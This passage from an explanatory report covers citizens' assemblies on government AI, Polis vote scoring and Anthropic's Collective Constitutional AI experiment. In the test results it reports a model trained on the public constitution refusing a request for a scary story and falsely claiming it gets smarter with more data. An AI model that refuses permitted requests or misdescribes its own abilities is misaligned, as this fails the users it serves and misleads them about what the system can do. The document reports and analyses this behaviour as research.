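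The Collingridge dilemma describes technologies that get harder to change as people come to rely on them. This is only partly true of AI software. Contracts, budgets and staff routines do become harder to change once a system is in use, but its supplier can replace the model overnight. A panel may therefore publish sound advice about a version that the operator no longer uses.

Consensus conferences are slow. The British one in the 1990s took 18 months to organise, as Guston notes, and an AI supplier may release several new models in that time. Assessment bodies have faced a milder form of this problem. In 2001, when the Swiss government suddenly brought forward a law on stem cells, the country's assessment centre published the interim results of an expert study without completing its usual review. The results came out in time for the debate but were checked less thoroughly. A lay panel's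 judgement would be much less valuable if the panel rushed its preparatory weekends.

An update can make a system better for some people and worse for others. Smart Check, for example, was corrected after the panel gave its advice, and the correction made things worse for parents. Unless a panel's report named the software version and the operator kept a public record of later changes, readers would wonder within a year or two whether the report applied to the current software, as campaigners did with Avola's assessments.

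Most updates are too trivial to justify reconvening the panel. An operator could agree in advance to reconvene it for certain changes, such as a new purpose, a new source of personal data or a marked rise in wrongful flags. Someone would have to watch for those changes, and a standing board is better placed to do so than a 14-person panel that disbanded after three days. The British Act provides an equivalent for vehicles by letting the government suspend or withdraw a system's authorisation after it is on the road.

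A panel's advice on what a city may use any model for needs revising much less often than its opinion of a particular model's accuracy, which is out of date as soon as the model changes. The Danish ban on genetic tests in hiring and insurance, for example, restricts employers and insurers however good the tests become. A rule that no algorithm may select welfare applicants by age would likewise still apply after every update, provided that somebody with access to each new version checks that it complies.

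## Citizens' assemblies on AI and what governments did with their advice

Most citizens' assemblies on AI have advised governments on what they may use it for, and such advice can outlast many versions of the software. Assemblies are larger than Danish consensus conferences, and their members usually vote on separate recommendations instead of agreeing on a single text. Assemblies seldom examine one algorithm closely, so their advice affects a working system only if a government turns it into rules and somebody applies them.

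### From 10,000 letters to 40 seats

Organisers usually start by posting invitations to randomly chosen addresses, and most recipients ignore them. If a county writes to 10,000 adults and 4 per cent volunteer, the organisers can fill a 40-seat assembly from 400 people. But people who will give up several weekends to talk about AI are not typical of the county.

Suppose also that 35 per cent of the adults have a degree and that graduates are about twice as likely to volunteer. Of the 3,500 graduates who get a letter, 210 volunteer (6 per cent), compared with 190 of the 6,500 others (2.9 per cent). If the organisers drew 40 volunteers at random, about 21 would be graduates. In a stratified lottery, they first use census figures to set quotas, here 14 seats for graduates and 26 for everyone else, and then draw names for each quota. Among people who get a letter, the average chance of getting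 a seat is then 0.4 per cent in both groups.

Opinions are harder to balance. Say one adult in five has strong feelings about AI, and 10 per cent of these people volunteer, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest. That produces 200 volunteers of each kind. If strong feelings are equally common among graduates and others, the quotas make no difference to them:

| Group | Share of the county | Share of the 400 volunteers | Seats in a plain lottery | Seats in a stratified lottery |
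|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 35% | 52.5% | 21 | 14 |
| People with strong feelings about AI | 20% | 50% | About 20 | About 20 |

The fifth of the county with strong feelings would get half the seats. Each of them starts with a 1 per cent chance of a seat, four times the chance of anyone else.

Organisers could also set quotas for volunteers' views on AI, but they would need to know what the whole county thinks, and people who answer surveys about AI are also volunteers. With only 40 seats, each extra quota makes the others harder to fill.

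The organisers of a 2025 assembly in French-speaking Switzerland measured this effect. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 were willing to attend for four days. People with a university-level education made up 44.0 per cent of respondents and 49.2 per cent of volunteers, and a weighted lottery reduced their share to 37.5 per cent of the 40 members. People well to the right politically made up 11.2 per cent of respondents, 6.8 per cent of volunteers and 8.1 per cent of the assembly. That last figure represents three of the 37 members who answered the question, so one more right-wing member would have nearly matched the share among respondents.

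The members also voted in Swiss referendums unusually often, and the lottery had no quota for voting frequency. The distortion is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the organisers could compare volunteers only with people who had answered the questionnaire. The organisers suspect that the technical subject discouraged people who felt they knew little about AI from answering.

Members listen to experts and question them, then work in small groups. Facilitators usually reshuffle the groups so that a few confident speakers don't dominate. The groups draft proposals, comment on each other's drafts and vote. The organisers don't write the proposals, but they have considerable influence over the result because they set the question, called the remit, and often choose the speakers.

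### Snohomish County's advice on its own AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents. In July 2025 its council voted 3–1 to hold a citizens' assembly (usually called a civic assembly in the US) on how the county government should use AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Nate Nehring, a Republican councillor, and Jared Mead, a Democrat, promoted the idea. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations.

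The organisers say the choice of subject was prompted by two public broadcasters, whose reporters had found staff in nearby cities using ChatGPT to write speeches, policy documents and replies to residents. But The Herald dates the council's vote to July and the reports to late August, so the reporting probably strengthened an existing plan.

Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. It selected 40 people by lottery, but 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final vote, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written with a company whose chief executive had addressed the assembly. With more than a quarter of its members gone, the group may no longer have matched the quotas met by the lottery. *Assembling in the Age of AI*, by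 the think tank New America, still describes the assembly as 40 residents. Each member received $500 for about 40 hours of work, and the organisers provided childcare.

Members met over three weekends in May and June 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, then studied a list of AI tools the county already used. The list, in effect a short register, included Microsoft Copilot, cameras from Flock Safety (the company behind Oakland's plate readers), and Cora, which helps emergency operators decide what to ask a caller. It surprised members, and one asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools.

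No county employees were there to answer questions. Nehring had recommended sending IT staff, but the county executive's office kept employees away "in order to protect the independence of the process", and several members complained. Independence is a fair reason to keep officials out of the drafting, but a poor reason to keep them from answering questions about their own software. Amsterdam's panel of benefit recipients questioned the developers of Smart Check at length and still told the city to stop.

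The remit also caused disagreement. Jessica Rhodes, who works in a primary school, thought the facilitators dismissed concerns about the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. An assembly that covered every concern about AI would probably have given the council less advice it could use.

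### What the 29 members agreed on

A recommendation needed 80 per cent of the vote to pass. Members approved 35 of more than 50, and the report also lists those that got between 50 and 80 per cent. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees rather than replace whole departments or types of job got 79 per cent. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one fewer than it needed.

The approved recommendations include these:

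- Use AI only where it is the best solution to a problem. This was the only unanimous one.
- Have an employee check any algorithmic result that harms a resident, and offer an appeal.
- Tell residents at once when they are dealing with an AI system, and disclose its use in replies to their emails.
- Audit each system as often as its risk warrants.
- Leave final decisions to humans.
- Create an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees.

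A department could easily adopt several of these recommendations without changing anything. Almost any department can argue that its chosen tool is the best solution, and Smart Check selected people for investigation but still left the final decision to a human. The recommendation on harmful results is much stronger, because an auditor could pull 50 cases and see whether an employee had checked each one and whether the resident was told how to appeal.

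Members also debated a limit on errors. One group wanted the county to stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, while others preferred 5 per cent. Either limit would need to specify how to calculate the error rate. In its first test, Smart Check would have met a 15 per cent limit if auditors had divided the number of Dutch applicants it wrongly flagged by the number of all Dutch applicants, but far exceeded it if they had divided by the number of Dutch applicants it flagged.

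The oversight board could settle such questions for each system. Mhindra Lukka, a member, wanted it to classify systems by risk and decide how to audit them. That would make it a standing board with a more technical job than Oakland's. Youngblood called the recommendations "pretty implementable" and said they did not involve steps such as creating a new department. But a board that audits software would still need staff, money and access to the systems, so this recommendation is likely to be among the hardest to carry out.

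### The county's response so far

The Herald wrote in January 2026 that the council was expected to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would or would not carry out and why, a commitment few assemblies get. Members were due to present their report on 8 July. The following week, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognised their work.

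Since then there appears to have been no public reply to the individual recommendations. Mead had said in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) that the council probably couldn't adopt all of them, but that he would be disappointed if it filed them away. New America invited both councillors to discuss the assembly on 2 November. Its announcement described the members' recommendations and the process, but did not mention any recommendation that the county had put into effect. Five months is a short time for legislation that needs hearings, so it is too early to call this a failure.

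The assembly may have influenced one council decision, but it would take evidence from the councillors to show it. In late June the council passed an emergency moratorium on data centres, to last at least six months while it prepares permanent rules (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). The moratorium could be matched to the environmental appendix, and Mead had watched the assembly's final vote in early June, so may have known what members thought. But the council acted about two weeks before the formal presentation, and the facilitators had kept the subject at the edge of the discussions.

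The council convened the assembly, but county departments run the software. Those departments answer to a separately elected executive, whose office kept staff away from the sessions. The council can pass an ordinance that binds the departments, but employees who never spoke to the assembly would then have to work out what "the best solution" or an "avenue for appeal" means for Cora or for the cameras.

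### The Swiss assembly that nobody had asked for

No government commissioned the assembly in French-speaking Switzerland. The AI centre of EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre and a foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for it. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed the process.

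The 40 members spent two weekends reducing eight clusters of issues to five, then wrote proposals for society and for policymakers. The report gives the total as 20, but its English translation lists only 19. Members asked for a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a label for work made by humans, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force on cybercrime. None of the proposals concerns a particular AI system. The audit body could eventually examine some systems, but parliament would first have to pass a law and fund the body.

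EPFL, the organiser, had an interest in the outcome. Marcel Salathé, a professor at its AI centre, gave the introductory talk, and one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as the first example. On average, members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with. They may well have reached the same view with a different host, since they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and universities were already by far the most trusted AI developers in the earlier survey. It would still have been wise to have someone outside EPFL choose the speakers.

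Two members of the national parliament spoke on the first day, but no authority promised to respond to the assembly's proposals. The assembly's members hoped the proposals would be "well received", and the EPFL AI Center intends to publicise the results and explore how they might inform later debates. Future Swiss legislation will be hard to attribute to the assembly, because the government had already decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and to prepare a bill for consultation by the end of 2026.

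### Belgium's panel and a law already written

Belgium's foreign ministry (FPS Foreign Affairs) organised a citizens' panel on AI for the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. The panel brought together 60 Belgians chosen by lot, according to the ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The ministry had held a panel on European democracy in 2021, which produced 50 recommendations.

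The AI panel produced nine "key messages" instead. One was that AI should help people at work without replacing them, as *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports. On 25 May 2024, the organisers presented the messages to politicians, companies and the King Baudouin Foundation, a large Belgian charity. Nobody seems to have committed to responding.

The panel presented its advice too late to have much influence on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Negotiators had agreed on the Act in December 2023, the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May, four days before the presentation. The panel might have affected how Belgium applies the Act, but the ministers who had invited it faced national elections two weeks after the presentation, and Belgium's presidency ended in June.

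Press Club, a Brussels media centre, described "some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the Act, especially on the environment and deepfakes. The criticism is a little unfair on deepfakes, since the Act requires people who publish them to disclose that they are artificial. The Act does less on the environment, where most of its provisions concern documentation and voluntary codes. To influence the text, the panel would have had to meet at least a year earlier.

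The messages were also too general for anyone to check whether a government had followed them. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes them as a general direction to follow, not as technical recommendations or specific measures for immediate use. One was a call for an ambitious European strategy on AI, which almost every government in Europe could say it supported, and many could have said so before the panel met.

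### Taiwan's assembly and the law against fraud

Supporters of citizens' assemblies on technology often cite Taiwan as the case where one quickly led to a law. In March 2024 the Ministry of Digital Affairs, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, texted 200,000 random phone numbers. About 450 people, chosen to resemble the population, then spent a day discussing how to protect the integrity of information online. They met by video in groups of about ten, and software managed the speaking order.

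Scammers were using fake videos of well-known Taiwanese people to sell bogus investments, and participants strongly supported making large platforms take more responsibility for online fraud. In July parliament passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, remove fraudulent ones when notified, and share liability for victims' losses if they neglect these duties. Audrey Tang, the digital minister until May, has described the law as a product of the assembly.

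The effect looks more modest under the test that Pfeffer and colleagues used in Berlin. Policy moved quickly towards what participants wanted, but the main ideas were not new. In 2023 parliament had already amended the law on investment services to make platforms disclose who was behind investment advertisements and to hold them liable alongside the advertiser if they broke the rules. The 2024 Act extended that approach to other advertising.

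The government would probably have passed some law of this kind anyway. Fraud was costing victims large sums, ministers had been publishing anti-fraud plans since 2022, and the cabinet approved its bill in May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly. Officials rarely write a complex law from scratch in that time, especially when several ministries have to coordinate. Participants in Stanford's method also usually rate proposals that the organisers have drafted. If a ministry already favours shared liability and puts it on the list, the participants' approval will match the ministry's later bill whether or not that approval influenced anyone.

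The assembly may have helped ministers defend the bill, an effect that a comparison of texts would miss. Platforms had reason to resist liability, and critics could have called the bill a threat to free speech. A minister could answer both with evidence that a cross-section of the public had considered the matter and wanted stricter rules. Policymakers in Brussels used the transport panel this way. Comparing drafts of the Taiwanese bill from before and after 23 March would show whether any clause changed, and interviews with the officials who wrote it could test whether they had needed the assembly's support.

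Even on the cautious account, this panel has a better record than the Swiss and Belgian panels. The ministry that asked the question was working on the problem and had a bill coming, so the panel's answer came in time to be used.

### Why "adopted" is hard to count

Larger studies have covered other kinds of participation. Font, Pasadas del Amo and Smith tracked what became of 611 proposals from 39 participatory processes in 25 Spanish municipalities, but did not try to establish what the councils would have done anyway. Font, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Cherry‐picking participation*, then analysed 571 of them to find out which kinds of proposals councils carried out.

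The design of the process made some difference to whether proposals survived, but their content mattered more. Participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of the council's money, did better than other formats, as did higher-quality processes. Proposals were less likely to survive if they were expensive or challenged existing policy, and more likely if they had support within the municipality. Most of these processes did not involve sortition or AI, but the same factors would apply to a county council considering 35 recommendations about software. An oversight board costs money every year and gives outsiders a say in what departments do, so it would be less likely to survive than a chatbot banner, which is cheap and uncontroversial.

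If modest proposals fare better, a high adoption rate may not mean that a panel had much influence. A government could adopt 19 of a panel's 20 proposals and reject the only important one. Members who want a high adoption rate would do best to propose what the government already plans to do. Berlin's government could count nearly all of its climate assembly's proposals as adopted largely because so many described existing plans.

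Honest counts of how many proposals a government has taken up can differ widely, as they did for the French climate convention of 2019–20. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, made 149 proposals. President Macron rejected three and promised to take forward the other 146, or 98 per cent. In February 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. A month later, as parliament was debating the resulting bill, the environmental news site Reporterre judged that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent of the proposals intact. Pfeffer later put the share taken up at about a third.

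The counts measure different things. Macron was announcing intentions, Reporterre was looking for unaltered text, the members were judging whether the response was adequate, and Pfeffer was looking for causes. For example, the convention proposed ending domestic flights wherever travellers had a low-carbon alternative that took less than four hours. The law set the limit at two and a half hours by train, which spared several busy routes. The government could count this proposal as adopted, a campaigner could count it as gutted, and a researcher could fairly count it as partial influence.

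The problem is worse for AI because a government can adopt a rule in full without any effect on the software. Suppose Snohomish's council passes an ordinance requiring humans to make all final decisions. Scorers would mark the recommendation as adopted, but if operators go on accepting whatever Cora suggests, callers will get the same service as before. A useful count would at least record whether the rule exists and whether a named system works differently because of it. None of the AI assemblies has reached the point where anyone could record the second.

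### Ireland's unanswered proposal

Ireland has more experience of turning an assembly's advice into law than any other country. Its parliamentary committee on AI has called for a citizens' assembly on the subject, but the government does not appear to have set one up. The committee's recommendation doesn't bind ministers, and both houses of parliament normally pass a resolution to establish an assembly and define its questions.

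The resolution that sets up an assembly is the most valuable part of the Irish model. The one for the 2016–18 assembly committed the government to respond in parliament to every recommendation and to give a timetable for any referendum it agreed to hold. The assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, a parliamentary committee examined the advice, and in 2018 voters approved the change by 66 per cent to 34.

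An AI assembly would rarely lead to a referendum, since most rules on government software don't need a change to the constitution. The duty to reply could work just as well without a referendum. An Irish assembly could also ask for departments' actual systems, their error rates and the officials responsible for them as a condition of meeting. Unless parliament makes the same commitment it made in 2016, the assembly would be in much the same position as Belgium's panel.

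### Whether anyone authorised them

Governments that ignore an assembly can often make the respectable argument that voters never chose its members. The philosopher Cristina Lafont developed a careful version of this argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). Before an assembly meets, its members may resemble the public. After three weekends of expert talks and discussion, they know more and think differently, as intended. The conclusions of these 40 people then no longer show what the public thinks, because everyone else missed the talks and discussion.

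A resident who wasn't in the assembly may disagree with those conclusions. That resident did not choose the members, cannot vote them out, and doesn't know whether those who shared the resident's values won or lost the argument. If officials follow the assembly anyway, they are in effect asking the resident to defer blindly to strangers. Lafont still thinks assemblies can be useful if they contribute their reasons to public debate, where others can be persuaded or object, but that they should not make decisions on everyone's behalf.

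The AI assemblies support her account of what deliberation does. The Swiss members came to see AI more favourably. In Snohomish, Hillary Moralez had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to accept that AI could help with translation and accessibility. She may have been right to change her mind, but a neighbour who shared her original view has no particular reason to adopt her new one.

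In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who has also proposed citizen deliberation on frontier AI, defends a larger role for assemblies. She points out that people already defer to elected politicians, many of whom they voted against, on laws they have never read. Parliaments also learn things the public does not. In her view, a lottery is a democratic way to choose representatives because it gives everyone an equal chance, whereas elections favour people with money, confidence and connections. The public doesn't have to authorise each member if it has authorised the institution, for instance by voting to create the assembly and set its powers.

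Her reply is convincing about deference in general, but the equal chance is mostly theoretical. In the worked example, so many people declined the invitation that a person with strong feelings about AI was four times as likely as others to get a seat. Better pay, or a legal duty to serve as on a jury, would reduce the difference. The public has also seldom authorised citizens' assemblies in the way she describes. Elected councillors passed a resolution supporting Snohomish's assembly, but the Swiss one had the backing of only a university and a foundation.

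Lafont's objection has limited force while assemblies only advise, because decisions are still made by elected councillors, whom voters can remove. The objection matters more when an assembly gains real power, which is also when governments are most likely to use its advice. The French president's promise to pass on proposals "without filter" probably gave the climate convention much of its influence, but it is close to what Lafont warns against.

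Ireland deals with this conflict by letting an assembly propose and the electorate decide. In March 2024, voters rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care by large majorities. Both came out of an earlier assembly on gender equality, but the government had changed the wording, so the result doesn't show how voters would have judged the assembly's own text.

Decisions about a chatbot or an emergency call system are too small for a referendum, but councillors could vote on each recommendation in public and give their reasons. Residents who disagree with the assembly could then complain to someone they can vote out. Snohomish's council was expected to do roughly this, and still could.

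## How public input is turned into instructions for an AI model

Governments that take a citizens' assembly's advice on AI still have to write rules and get departments to apply them. An AI developer that trains a model to follow a written constitution can use public input more directly, by training the model on principles that members of the public supply. Several steps still separate a person's opinion from the model's behaviour, and the developer's staff make choices at every one.

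In the best-documented attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans for rules for a chatbot, then trained a small experimental model on the results. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they believe it was the first language model trained on principles gathered from the public in this way.

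### Who took part and what they were asked

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. The company did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample by race. Participants also had to say that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this filter, people had submitted confused or off-topic statements. The researchers assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by then. But the filter required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than the average American.

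The researchers used a modified version of Polis, an open-source platform where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic already used. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They did not discuss the statements with each other, as members of an assembly would, and they saw no examples of how a chatbot might behave under a given rule.

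Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or impossible to achieve through this kind of training, which left 275. *Collective Constitutional AI*, an October 2023 Anthropic blog post with the same title as the paper, includes among the rejected statements a proposal to keep people with criminal records from using AI. A constitution can't do that, but the example shows how narrow the question was. Participants could influence how the chatbot answered, but not who could use it or whether the company should build it.

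The votes were also spread thinly. Even if all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received an average of about 139, from roughly one participant in seven.

### How Polis scores a statement

If Polis simply counted votes, a large group could overrule a small one on every question. To prevent this, the software sorts participants into opinion groups and looks for statements that all the groups support. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the steps:

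1. The software records each "agree" as 1, each "disagree" as −1 and each "pass" as 0. If someone did not see a statement, it fills the gap with the average of the votes that others cast on it.
2. It uses these numbers to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
3. It divides the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
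4. For each statement, it estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree, and multiplies the estimates together.

The estimate for each group is:

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in a group has voted. They make little difference in large groups. "Pass" votes count towards the total, so each one lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

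Suppose there are two groups, of 800 and 200 people, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Group of 800 | Group of 200 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 760 agree (95%) | 40 agree (20%) | 80% | 761/802 × 41/202 = 0.19 |
| Statement B | 560 agree (70%) | 140 agree (70%) | 70% | 561/802 × 141/202 = 0.49 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but B scores about two and a half times as high. The scoring rule favours statements that every group can accept. It gives the group of 200 as much influence as the group of 800, so a small group united against a statement can defeat it. This protects minorities from rules that would harm them, but also lets them block rules that most people badly want.

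A minority has this protection only if the software puts it in a group of its own. Suppose 50 of the 800 people reject a statement because it would harm them, and everyone else agrees with it. The statement scores 0.93 if the software doesn't put those 50 in their own group, and about 0.02 if it does. People with a rare disability, for example, may disagree with one another about most things and so end up scattered across the map. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups.

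Polis sorted Anthropic's participants into two groups, which had 708 and 386 people before the researchers removed invalid entries. For privacy and ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues did not analyse the votes by demographic group, so their results can't show whether any demographic minority was outvoted.

### Why no way of combining votes is neutral

A better formula would not solve the problem entirely. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, recommend that developers learn from social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. Its best-known result, published by the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group. Arrow wanted such a rule to meet four conditions:

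- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It produces a complete and consistent order.
- It puts A above B if everybody does.
- It decides between A and B only by how people rank those two.

He proved that the only rules meeting all four conditions are dictatorships, where the group's ranking always follows one person's preferences.

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the consequences with 23 voters and three options, which could be three possible replies from a chatbot:

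| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The same ballots produce three different winners under three counting methods. If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. In an instant run-off, C is eliminated first because it has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares two replies at a time. Voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The method breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

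Arrow's theorem does not strictly apply to Polis, because participants approve or reject statements without ranking them. But a statement's Polis score has a similar weakness. It depends partly on how people voted on other statements, because Polis uses those votes to group participants.

Near-identical options can also distort the result. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 per cent of a group want to eat at a Chinese restaurant and 48 per cent at an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, its supporters split evenly and the Indian restaurant wins. Duplicates can also skew standard methods of training chatbots on human ratings, and chatbots often produce nearly identical replies.

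Some rules for combining ratings reward exaggeration. If two people rate a reply 6 out of 10 and a third honestly gives it 3, the average is 5. The third person can pull it down to 4 by giving the reply 0. The median stays at 6 either way, so it is harder to manipulate, but it ignores how strongly the third person objects.

### From statements to principles

The length of Anthropic's own constitution determined how much of the public's contribution was included. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, because they worried that training might fail with a document of a very different length.

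The cut-off score was 0.723. With two groups, a statement needed about 85 per cent support in both, or nearly unanimous support in one and about 72 per cent in the other. Neither statement in the worked example would have passed.

The team then merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's. By the team's count, about half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described desirable behaviour more often, while Anthropic's mostly described what to avoid.

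The scoring rule excluded most of the political statements. The researchers had labelled eight of their own starting statements potentially controversial, including ones about free speech, marginalised communities and historical injustice, but only the one against conspiracy theories has a clear counterpart in the final list. The rule excluded both a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, but kept the principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities". Users will still ask the chatbot about free speech, and without a principle on it, the answers will depend on the rest of the model's training.

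Anthropic published a list of its judgement calls. The team had considered or could have used other options at nearly every step:

| Step | What the team did | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing participants | Sampled US adults familiar with generative AI | Recruit through social media or groups such as Black in AI |
| Choosing a platform | Used Polis | Use All Our Ideas, where people choose between pairs of statements |
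| Handling duplicates | Merged them | Keep them, so that popular ideas carry more weight |
| Selecting statements | Stopped at 95 ideas | Keep them all and give higher-scoring ones more weight in training |
| Wording principles | Rewrote each statement | Insert the original words into a fixed sentence |

None of the team's choices looks like an attempt to steer the result, and the company was unusually open about them. But a less scrupulous developer could use the same steps to get the constitution it wanted. Outsiders would find that hard to detect without the raw votes, which this team published.

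### How the principles trained a model

Constitutional AI, the training method Anthropic used, has four main steps:

1. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. The model produces two answers to a new prompt, and a second model, the grader, picks the one that fits a principle better.
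3. Developers use the grader's choices to train a third model, which gives any answer a score.
4. The first model goes through further training that rewards high-scoring answers.

The grader therefore has to interpret a phrase like "the most good qualities" without a participant to explain it. The principles also don't control everything, since in this experiment judgements about which answers were helpful came from human feedback collected separately.

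The researchers trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small Anthropic model of the time. The "Public" model used the public constitution and the "Standard" model used Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so the researchers could attribute any difference in behaviour to the constitutions.

The team used the same practice prompts for both models, which limited the public's influence. Anthropic later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The model can't learn much from a principle about disability if hardly any prompts involve disability.

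The other decision was how to balance harmlessness and helpfulness. The first versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Staff corrected this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, which no participant had voted on, and found that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected.

### What the tests found

The two models had almost the same abilities, as these results from Huang and colleagues show:

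| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge questions (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows are Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess, based on 500 comparisons between each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the Standard model about 53 times in 100. The researchers call the gap "only just statistically significant" and describe the models as equivalent overall. That is reasonable given the size of the gap, but the only significant difference in the human ratings favoured the company's constitution. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but the text treats a higher score as better.)

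The result in favour of the public constitution came from the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests whether a model falls back on a stereotype when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The Public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions, with the biggest improvements for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic described the difference as clear but small.

On political questions, the Public model's answers resembled those of every American political group slightly less than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points. The researchers think this is because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often.

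The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the Public and Standard models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the Standard model declined to take a view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused, apparently following a principle to choose the response that is "least scary".

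Another of the public's principles favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When the researchers asked the Public model whether it could learn new things, it replied "Absolutely!" and said it got smarter with more data. The Standard model answered, more accurately, that new conversations did not change it. People who agreed with the principle presumably wanted a chatbot that improves, but the training seems to have produced one that claimed to improve. The researchers chose these examples for contrast, so the examples do not show how often the models differed.

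The experiment isolated the effect of the constitution, but not the effect of public participation. Anthropic's staff could have written principles about accessibility and objectivity themselves and might have got the same reduction in bias. The researchers also report only one model for each constitution, so it is hard to know how much of a small difference would reappear if they repeated the training. They did not test whether either model followed each of its principles.

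### Later evidence on whether models follow a constitution

*C3AI* (February 2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle. Some have since started to measure how well constitutions work.

*Reflect* (2026) tested two ways of fine-tuning GPT-4.1 Mini on answers that a model had revised according to a set of principles. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 1.68 for keeping to the principles. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the score only to 1.70, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good answers, raised it to 4.60. If this result holds more widely, a developer could adopt a public constitution word for word and still barely change the model's behaviour, because of a choice of training method that participants would never hear about.

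*MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or doing good for the patient, were already high and barely changed, while scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice started lower and changed the most. So a constitution may have little effect on values that models already follow well and more effect on values they follow less well.

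These two studies concern how well a written text steers a model, whoever wrote it. Other researchers are looking for better ways to derive the text from what people think. *Beyond Preferences* (2026), for example, draws principles from people's reasons and values and uses them to train a version of the Mistral model. The 2023 experiment is probably still the most detailed direct comparison of a public constitution with a developer's.

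Other developers, including OpenAI and Meta, have run programmes for public input. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers the subject briefly, concludes that such efforts do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted". Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the much longer constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 does not mention the company's own experiment.

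### Asking which value is wiser

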